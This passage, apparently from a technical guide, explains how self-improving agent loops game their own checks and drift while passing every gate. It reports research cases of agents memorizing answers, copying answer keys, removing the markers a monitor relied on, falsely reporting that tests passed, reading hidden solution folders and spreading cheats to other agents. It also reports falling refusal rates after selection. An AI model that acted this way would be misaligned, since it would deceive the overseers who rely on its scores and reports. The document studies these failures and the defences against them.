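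## How do loops end up gaming their own checks?

A loop games its check when it raises the measured score without making the improvement that the score was meant to show. Researchers also call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. Like luck, gaming leads a gate to keep changes that are not improvements, but it needs a different remedy. A measured gain has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + distortion + luck

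Luck changes from one measurement to the next, and adding tasks reduces its effect on the score. Adding tasks doesn't reduce distortion, which is the amount by which a trick raises the score. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, but a trick adds ten points to its score. With 40 tasks, luck might typically move the result by seven points, so a strict gate could reject the candidate. With 4,000 tasks, luck moves it by only 0.7 points, so the same gate will accept the candidate. E-processes and error budgets don't prevent this, because they limit only the mistakes that luck causes.

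Testing on new tasks exposes memorized answers, but a trick that fools the scoring program works just as well on new tasks. An audit that uses the same scoring program will show the same false gain.

A loop can game its checks without any intent to cheat. Any flaw in a check, such as a bug in a test or a bias in a judge, gives some bad changes a high score. A loop that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those with high scores will tend to find these bad changes.

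### False gains and how people noticed them

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrite prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code rating. One loop tried to bring a model's code ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference ratings. The proposer replaced the model's marking guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program filled each gap with a 3. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate kept the change. A person found the problem in an audit.

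In another loop, a judge compared the system's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The proposer added a standard opening full of those keywords, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

In some early runs, agents could read files, and their workspace still held old result files containing the correct answers. The agents copied the answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. One case exposed the copying because its answer key mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent honestly analysing the case would do. In a clean workspace without tools, the same system passed 32 cases, or 68%. A statistical gate would not have caught the copying, because the copied answers produced 15 wins and no losses, and ZayxShawn's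 PACE needs only eight straight wins to accept a candidate.

A loop can also discard a genuine solution for one that only games the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write large programs, including a C compiler. One candidate, a genuine 7,900-line compiler, passed 53% of the tests visible to the agent and 43% of a hidden set. A later candidate, a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The loop selected the table because it compared candidates only on the visible tests.

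### Two agents in the same loop

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two agents identical *autoresearch* loops, and only one memorized answers. The task came from an app that checks how well people have memorized the Quran. Speech recognition turns a recording into text. A program must then decide which verses the person recited and which words belong to each verse, or reject the recording if it isn't a recitation. The score adds up the errors in these three jobs, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

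The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. Neither was allowed to edit the scoring program. In the first round, the loop scored every candidate on all 258 recordings, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers after each miss. The table's last column shows how many verse numbers the agent wrote directly into its final program.

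| Run | Experiments | Best score | Verse numbers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 13 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 12 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 13 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 30 | 0.006 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 16 | 0.010 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.005 | 41 |

All six runs used much the same method. They standardized the spelling, used short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, when the Claude runs had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores between 0.026 and 0.044. Much of its later progress came from special cases, such as a program that contained the garbled transcript of a single recording, paired with its answer. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which got about 0.008 because it was inconsistent about two recordings.

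Claude refused to write rules for single recordings and called its remaining failures "structurally unwinnable". The instructions did not forbid memorizing, so both agents had followed them.

For the second round, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, and gave each run its own fresh copy of the project. This time none of the programs contained verse numbers.

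| Run | Training score | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's large lead on the training recordings did not carry over. Its second run scored poorly on the held-out set because it accepted a recording that wasn't a recitation. The set had only two such recordings, so that one mistake worsened the score by 0.5 points. Without that part of the score, Codex did better on average than Claude (0.085 against 0.121), and its scores varied less. The researchers had expected the opposite after the first round. Codex's extra tuning apparently wasted effort without making its programs worse on new recordings.

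The difference in memorizing held across all three runs of each agent in the first round but disappeared in the second. It is therefore weak evidence that one agent is more prone to cheating than the other, and Askarbekuly and colleagues warn against reading it as a lasting trait. Six further runs with two other tools, Cursor and Antigravity, also produced no memorized answers under the second set of rules.

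It is unclear which of the four changes mattered most. The researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure" in their conclusion, but they note in their analysis that the other changes had already made memorizing useless. They also recommend checking any memory feature the agent itself has and reporting each part of a score separately, because one rare error can otherwise dominate the overall score.

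The loop was still very useful. The best program scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it has since replaced in the app. The researchers used the held-out results to choose that program, so its score may slightly overstate how well it performs.

### The agent that removed its own markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check even though its designers had hidden the checking code. The model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool use when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote a command to run a project's tests and then a report that all six had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate 150-round search for a version of the agent that would not do this.

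To detect invented tool use, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version worked on three programming tasks and got an average score between 0 and 2. Version 96 scored 1.67 without gaming. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried fixes such as deleting invented tool calls from the output.

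Version 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check searched for markers, found none, and reported no invented tool use, but the problem remained.

The agent could edit the code that produced the markers, so it changed what the checking functions received without changing the functions themselves. Zhang and colleagues add that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions, though they give no rates.

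### How often coding agents take shortcuts

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often five leading models use a shortcut they happen to find. They put the solutions and tests for 89 programming and command-line tasks in a folder called `admin` in the agent's workspace, with each task's folder holding only its own files. A monitor recorded every access to those files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the files, for each warning it was given.

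| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably includes some innocent behaviour. A note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it. The general warning is closer to real use, because a person who knew about the leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not help with Gemini. A specific ban worked better, though in one run GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them.

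These rates depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues also ran all the models except Gemini on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where some tests contradict the task description, so passing them requires cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 used the `admin` folder more than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

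A low score on hidden tests is weaker evidence of gaming. In *SpecBench*, programs written by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had pass rates 43 to 48 percentage points higher on visible tests than on hidden ones, both with *autoresearch* and with two alternative loops. But Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate tricks like the compiler table. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from joined tables. A gate that runs only the visible tests would wrongly accept such a program, just as it would accept one that used a deliberate trick.

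### Cheating that spreads

One agent's cheating can also lead others to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem came from ImpossibleBench and included a visible test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, far fewer than in Roth and colleagues' tests. The clear rule and the option to stop may partly explain the difference, although the models also differed.

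In teams, each agent could read its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled as accepted or not by the system. Even in the first round, when there was no code to read, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents worked alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without it.

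Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect:

- When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat, against 96% without the note.
- When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated anyway.

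Vaid offers two explanations. Agents seem to take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows agents how to pass the test, even if it was rejected.

Cheating partly carried over to new problems. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

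Claude Opus 5.5, the exception, never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A loop's designer shouldn't assume that every Claude model would do the same. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents in a different setting. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats there far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open models could induce stronger closed models to cheat.

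A keep-or-revert loop usually has a shared record too, its log of past attempts, which in *autoresearch* includes the failed ones. If a candidate games the main score and a second check catches it, the gate reverts the code. But if the log still shows the code and its high score, the proposer has a worked example of how to raise that score. This can matter even with a single agent. In one of Vaid's experiments, 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat that the record presented as their own earlier, accepted attempt.

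It therefore seems sensible to keep the full log for people and remove gamed candidates from the proposer's copy. Vaid suggests testing whether this stops the spread but has not done so. A proposer that knows nothing about the trick may also find it again, so a short warning in place of the code might work better. When the record did not label a teammate's cheat as accepted, one chat message naming the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, and a note placed in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

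Vaid's setting is extreme because no honest solution could pass. In most loops an honest improvement can raise the score, so the incentive to cheat should be weaker. It may grow late in a run, when honest gains become rare. In another of the experiments, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time, compared with 0% when the record was empty.

### Defences and their costs

No automatic gate can stop all gaming and still accept every real improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for programs that can run any computation. For any gate that always reaches a decision, someone can write a candidate that runs a copy of the gate on the candidate's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. The proof shows that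 such candidates exist, but not that a proposer is likely to find one. With a fixed time limit and a fixed number of candidates, a gate can run them all and judge them correctly, but only by their score within that limit.

Practical defences each deal with a particular kind of gaming.

| Failure | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate changes the scoring program or its inputs | Scoring and logging code that the loop can't edit | A person has to fix any faults in it |
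| The candidate memorizes answers | Hidden tests | More tests to write, or fewer tasks to learn from |
| The agent finds the answer key | A planted task that no honest agent can pass | One extra task per suite |
| The agent copies from other runs | A fresh workspace for every run | Useful lessons disappear as well |
| The agent changes its explanation to fit the result | A prediction recorded before the run | An extra step in every round |

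Protecting the evaluator from edits isn't enough on its own, since Codex memorized answers in a loop whose scoring program it couldn't edit. The protection also has to cover everything the evaluator reads, as the missing markers showed. Wahi goes further and separates the roles. The model that proposes a change has no tools and can't apply it, and fixed rules can overrule a second model's approval. In about 50 rounds, these rules rejected or reversed 13 changes, including six that lowered the pass rate and three that told the system to read files or run commands. The 13 also include the placeholder marking guide, which Wahi says the early gate had accepted. There was no comparison run without the rules. Removing the tools caused trouble because old prompts still told agents to use them, and it took two attempts to write an instruction that stopped this.

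**Hidden tests.** A gate that used *SpecBench*'s hidden tests would have kept the genuine compiler, which passed 43% of them, and rejected the table, which passed none. This protection takes a lot of work, since the benchmark averages 93 hidden tests per task, compared with 59 visible ones. Showing the agent more tests instead narrowed the gap between visible and hidden results from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

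Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, put hidden scores inside a loop that rewrites an AI research agent. Each version of the agent works towards a visible score, but the gate grades its results on data that version never sees. In eight days, the gate kept seven of 99 rewrites. The researchers then measured gaming on a different kind of task, writing faster code for graphics chips, by checking whether a speed-up measured in isolation survived in a full training program. The gaming rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Without a second loop that used visible scores, it is impossible to tell whether hiding the scores caused the fall.

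One of the changes in the final agent repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop fixed the fault when it could have exploited it. But an agent whose code can repair the scoring can also damage it. Part of the recorded gain may also come from the repair.

Hidden tests also become less reliable if the gate uses them in every round, as any reused validation set does. Small hidden sets detect only large problems. Most of Wahi's had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the score by 12 to 25 percentage points.

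**Planted impossible tasks.** The faulty contract case exposed the copied answers by accident, and Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. A perfect score then triggers an investigation. This works for any leak of the answer key, including one nobody anticipated. It would not expose a prompt full of words that raise the judge's scores, because that system would still fail the impossible case.

**Fresh workspaces.** In Askarbekuly and colleagues' second round, a Codex run read old logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution through the project's shared git history. Twice, Claude runs saved notes for "future runs" in the agent's long-term memory. No rule forbade either. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and started each new one from a copy without history, other solutions or test data. In Vaid's experiment with fresh agents, most of the carry-over disappeared along with the old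 conversation, which is some evidence that a new start helps. But a loop with no record of past attempts will also repeat failed ideas, so it still needs a filtered log.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that trains four-legged robots to navigate in simulation. Before every experiment, a written "experiment card" must state what the agent expects and what result would prove it wrong, and nobody can change these entries once the experiment runs. Another agent checks the code against the card before training starts. This makes it harder to present a lucky or unexplained gain as a planned success, but it catches gaming only if the prediction is specific. A trick that raises the score would fulfill the prediction "the score will rise", but might not fulfill "the robot will hit fewer obstacles in crowded rooms".

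The loop's agents disproved about three-quarters of their own predictions, so they were evidently willing to record failures. The study reports that the cards and strict roles prevented the aimless fine-tuning seen in an earlier loop. But it did not test whether recorded predictions reduce gaming, because both versions of the loop used the cards and differed only in whether the agents could consult a stored record of a researcher's preferences.

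## What can drift while every accepted change passes?

A gate restricts only the properties it measures. It may require a coding agent to pass its tests and raise a benchmark score without checking whether the agent still refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty or writes readable code. Each accepted change can shift those unmeasured properties slightly, and after fifty rounds the total shift can be large. This gradual change is called *drift*, and it can happen without a lucky score or a trick that fools the tests. It differs from bio-creep, in which a margin lets a measured property fall a little at a time.

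Suppose a loop is improving a coding assistant. The gate measures the share of tasks the assistant completes, but not the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Each proposal moves each share up or down by one percentage point. The shares usually move in opposite directions, because an assistant that hesitates less completes more tasks and refuses fewer requests.

| Change in tasks completed | Change in refusals | Share of proposals | Greedy gate |
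|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 40% | Keeps |
| +1 | +1 | 10% | Keeps |
| −1 | +1 | 40% | Reverts |
| −1 | −1 | 10% | Reverts |

In 40 rounds, the greedy gate keeps about 20 of these proposals, of which 16 lower the refusal rate and four raise it. The task score rises by 20 points and the refusal rate falls by 12. On average, the proposals change neither property, so selection causes the whole decline in the refusal rate. If the two properties were unrelated, the refusal rate would be as likely to rise as to fall, but 20 random steps would still typically move it by four or five points.

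Measuring the refusal rate as well would prevent the decline but slow the loop down. A gate that rejected every fall in refusals would keep only the four changes that improve both properties, so the task score would rise by four points instead of 20. If the gate let the refusal rate fall up to three points below its original level, it could keep about seven more changes, for a total gain of 11 points.

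### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for *misevolution*, their term for unintended harmful changes, in existing self-improving systems. They studied changes to an agent's workflow, memory, model weights and tools.

The workflow test is the closest to a keep-or-revert loop. AFlow rewrites the program that coordinates a language model's steps and searches for versions that score well. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and selected the version with the best score. They then gave the original and selected versions requests for harmful code. In the memory test, the coding agent SE-Agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies for later use. It then received similar harmful requests while able to see those strategies.

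| System | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow (workflow) | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow (workflow) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent (memory) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The selected workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions independently and picked one, and it tended to prefer more detailed solutions. In one case, it picked a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated attack. The safety instructions in the last column told AFlow's selection step to pay attention to safety, and told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and not rules. Neither instruction restored the original refusal rate. The AFlow figures describe a single selected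 workflow, so they don't show how often other searches would end the same way.

Memory can also cause sudden drift. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, safety stayed stable for about 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those points, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories in which a questionable shortcut had worked well, and showed them to seven leading models. With the histories, the models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without them, they never did. The test doesn't measure how often a real agent would collect such misleading memories.

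Changes to a model's weights had a more gradual effect. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Safety fell in every version tested, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Measurements every ten steps showed a slow decline. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

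In the tool tests, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless job and later reused it where a flaw could do damage. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the later tasks were unsafe. These results show that a loop that accepts any working tool will probably accept many insecure ones. They don't measure drift, because the tests had no earlier version to compare with.

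*SEABench* (2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared overall safety before and after self-improvement without tracing individual failures to the changes that caused them. Some failures might have happened by chance or for unrelated reasons. Its benchmark is meant to trace failures in agents that change their files, memory and skills over long periods.

### Putting safety in the gate

Later work found the same problem in a wider range of systems. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving reusable skills, and all 21 saved unsafe skills. Performance on harmless tasks rose in 15 combinations, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17, so at least 11 became both more useful and more harmful. In 15 combinations, the harm carried over to a new session, where an innocent request could bring up an unsafe procedure.

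The same study tested a remedy, SafeEvolve, which checks each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it for a later task. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while usefulness during learning changed by at most 0.4 points. Protecting an unmeasured property can therefore require a much smaller tradeoff than in the coding assistant example.

Another option is to make safety the main score. *SHE* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites the control code around a model to raise a safety score, subject to a constraint on usefulness. The constraint is necessary because a gate that measured only refusals would favour an agent that refuses everything. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) takes a similar approach and measures risk and usefulness separately, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other. Both papers' loops keep the evaluation fixed during the run. According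 to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every accepted update, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too.

Many optimizers still measure only task performance. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) presents an optimizer for agents' prompts, tools and control code, and warns that the optimizer does not determine whether the resulting behaviour meets safety or privacy requirements. The paper recommends separate safety regression checks throughout optimization and release.

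### A learner too flexible for its data

One kind of drift makes the validation score less trustworthy. If a loop keeps making a learner more flexible, the learner can eventually fit almost any pattern in its data, including those that arose by chance.

Statisticians measure this flexibility, or *capacity*, by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of models can fit however those examples are labeled. For example, the set of rules that answer "yes" to every number above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can fit either label for one number, but with two numbers they can't answer "yes" to the smaller and "no" to the larger.

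In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) apply this idea to learners that can change their own design. They conclude that a finite number of examples can still guarantee good learning, whatever the source of the data, if and only if all the models the learner could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension.

Limiting each version separately is not enough. For example, 1,024 versions that each contain one fixed rule have no flexibility individually, but together they could cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of labelling ten yes-or-no examples. A loop that chose among them could fit any ten labels perfectly without learning anything.

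A learner can cross the limit through a series of reasonable-looking changes. If each change adds capacity and the learner still fits the current data at least as well as before, a gate based on that fit accepts it. The proof that this will happen also assumes a small reward for added capacity. Without that reward, unlimited growth is possible but not inevitable.

The proposed remedy is a gate with two parts. It accepts a candidate only if:

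- candidate's validation error ≤ incumbent's validation error − (2ε + τ)
- the candidate's set of models lies inside a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K

Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε is an allowance for measurement error that holds for every model in the family at once. If the incumbent has a validation error of 30%, ε is two points and τ is one point, the candidate needs a validation error of 25% or less. Its true error is then at most 27%, while the incumbent's is at least 28%, so the change lowers true error by at least one point. Because every accepted change must do this, the gate can accept at most ten changes if the original version's true error is 30% and the best possible is 20%.

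The loop can use the same validation set in every round, as long as nobody chooses the family, the cap or the margin by looking at the results. Wu and colleagues' error budget, by contrast, needs new evidence for each test. But the two-part gate needs a large validation set, because the allowance is:

ε = c × √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

In this formula, n is the number of validation tasks, δ is the chance that the allowance is too small, and c is a constant that the theory does not specify. With c = 1, K = 31 and δ = 0.05, reducing 2ε to ten percentage points takes about 13,600 tasks.

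An earlier version of the paper tested the gate on an artificial classification problem with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples. Each change raised the degree of a polynomial, which made the model more flexible. The two-part gate stopped early, with a test error of 35.0%. A rule that accepted every change that made the model more flexible and fitted the training data at least as well ended at 40.9%. Because 35% of the labels had been deliberately flipped, the two-part gate's error was about as low as any method could achieve.

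That comparison is weak evidence about the cap on capacity, because the competing rule ignored the validation set. The margin alone may have produced the advantage. The experiment also set the constant c to 0.10, which makes ε about 7.5 points. The ordinary margin of error for a single model on 60 examples is about 12 points, so c was too low for the guarantee to apply. The current version of the paper contains only the theory.

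Applying the cap to a language-model agent is harder still, since nobody knows the VC dimension of a prompt combined with memory and tools. Wang and colleagues suggest tracking a substitute, such as the number of parameters, documents or tools, but acknowledge that finding one that stays valid when several parts change together is an open problem. The guarantee also fails if the loop can loosen its own gate.

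### SAHOO's drift alarm

A loop can also measure how far its behaviour has moved from the original and stop if it has moved too far. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) combined this check with explicit constraints and an estimate of the risk of losing earlier gains. They tested the combination on Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers to the same tasks for up to 20 rounds.

The alarm uses a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answers with the original ones:

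drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The first term uses a numerical representation of the text to measure the change in an answer's meaning. The second measures how the overall spread of answers has shifted, the third covers features such as length and lists, and the fourth covers word frequencies. Comparing with the original prevents many small changes from going unnoticed, as in Feng and colleagues' approval policies.

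The constraints are specific requirements, such as valid code or no invented facts. The regression risk is the estimated chance that the next round will fall well below the best result so far:

risk = Φ((best score − δ − forecast) / σ)

The forecast extends the recent trend, σ is the past variation in scores, δ is the smallest drop that matters, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With a best score of 0.80, a forecast of 0.78, a δ of 0.05 and a σ of 0.04, the risk is about 23%. A further adjustment raises the risk estimate when scores are falling. The loop stops if the risk or the drift index passes its threshold, if an answer satisfies none of its constraints, or if progress stalls.

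Sahoo and colleagues set the drift threshold from a small calibration run. Experts marked which answers had drifted substantially, and the researchers chose the weights that best separated these from the rest. They then picked the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifted answers that trigger one. This threshold was 0.44 for all three types of task. The calibration used 54 observations from 18 tasks with three rounds each, although another passage in the paper gives the number of tasks as six. An F1 score gives no extra weight to a missed case of dangerous drift, so a cautious user might prefer a lower threshold.

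| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Each row covers 63 tasks. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8% in relative terms, and it was the only area with violations, including 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence. The explicit constraints detected this problem, but the average drift index for truthfulness stayed well below the threshold.

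That is unsurprising, because the index measures distance, not harm. Changing "this dose is safe" to "this dose is not safe" barely alters the words or the structure, and may make little difference to the numerical representation of meaning. Turning a correct paragraph into a correct list can raise the index much more. Sahoo and colleagues add that staying close to the original model offers no protection if that model is already misaligned.

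The SAHOO study did not run the loop without the safeguards, so its results can't show whether the safeguards prevented any damage. The model also received feedback based on reference answers to the tasks it was revising, and the study had no separate audit set, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks stopped improving within the limit, giving 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. SAHOO's combination of checks is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence that its drift alarm works.

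### What a revert leaves behind

A loop that detects drift can try to undo it. Git can restore a program exactly, but an agent may also have memories, saved skills and trained weights that git doesn't track. Reverting only the code or the prompt leaves those in place.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with a small GPT-4.1-mini agent. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive ones. After the agent had built up memories under the edited version, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the answers to five tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the revert, so the share of the shift that remained was:

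(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained after the revert. However, the agent had formed its memories while talking to users who rewarded speed and confidence, and those users might have made it more decisive even without the edit. The experiment had no control in which an agent with the original description had the same conversations. It shows that memories can outlast a revert, but not that the edited description caused the whole remaining effect.

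Removing bad memories one at a time is also difficult, because later memories may depend on them. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote reusable skills while solving command-line tasks and kept them all. Its success rate peaked at 62.3% in round 3, with 105 skills, and fell to 50.0% by round 5, with 179. Deleting the eight skills identified as harmful recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, while also deleting every skill derived from them recovered 6.7.

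One harmful skill was about git conflicts. In the next round, it influenced two new skills for merging and rearranging code. Deleting the original left both in place, and the agent still failed four of seven git-related test tasks. Finding skills influenced by a harmful one requires a record of which skills the agent could see when it wrote each new one, and existing skill libraries don't keep that record.

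Restoring the whole round-3 library from a saved copy would have brought back the earlier agent and recovered the remaining 5.6 points, but it would also have removed every useful skill written since. Shang and colleagues recommend checking skills before the agent can use them. Their gate tests each skill alone and then with others, and the agent with this gate reached 72% with 37 skills.

That figure comes from the 50 tasks the agent used to write its skills, and the uncertainty on such a small set is large. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, the gated library led the ungated one by 3.5 points instead of 22, scoring 69.0% to 65.5%. A basic set of three skills scored 57.5%.

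Even a complete restoration can't recover computing time or undo emails the agent has sent. It also can't erase what the proposer has learned about the validation set, unless the loop restores the proposer's memory too. The loop can save everything that affects the agent's behaviour as one snapshot. The proposer still needs its record of failed attempts, so the loop can keep that record outside the snapshot, as *autoresearch* does with its log.

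### When drift is welcome

A loop is meant to change a system, so a drift index of zero would mean it had achieved nothing. Tallam accepts that systems should adapt, and considers drift a problem when small, reasonable updates add up to behaviour that was "never explicitly authorized". This is a better criterion than distance from the original, but it requires somebody to decide in advance what the loop may change.

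A company might let its customer-service agent give shorter answers and faster refunds, but require it to follow the refund policy as reliably as the original agent did. The loop can then test each protected property against the original agent, with a separate non-inferiority margin for each. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a suitable design for this, keeping the language model fixed while the agent gathers experience and measuring the success rate of attacks before and after.

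The same shift can be welcome or unwelcome depending on its cause. Refunds might double because the agent is correctly following a more generous company policy, or because it has learned that refunds earn high ratings and is giving away money without permission. Customer ratings might rise in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two. Undoing the suspected change on a copy of the agent and repeating the same requests would show whether that change was responsible. The change's recorded purpose would show whether anybody had intended the effect.

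A list of protected properties will always miss some that nobody thought of. To find those, the loop can run the original and current versions on the same random sample of real requests and show their answers side by side.

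## When should the loop hand the decision to a person?

Suppose a candidate solves six tasks that the incumbent fails and fails three that the incumbent solves. A fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The loop can revert the candidate and risk losing a good idea, run both versions on more tasks, or hand the decision to a person.

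Running more tasks helps when the open question is how large the gain is, which a person can't settle by reading the code. Even the experienced researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed. A person can help decide whether the gain is worth the new failures. If the six new successes are formatting jobs and the three new failures are customer refunds, running another 4,000 tasks would measure the trade more precisely without showing whether the company wants it.

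A purely statistical gate never refers a decision to a person. *SAGE*'s gate "abstains" when the evidence is weak, but abstaining keeps the incumbent, as a rejection does, and no one is notified. Developers who want a loop to refer such cases to a person have to build that in separately.

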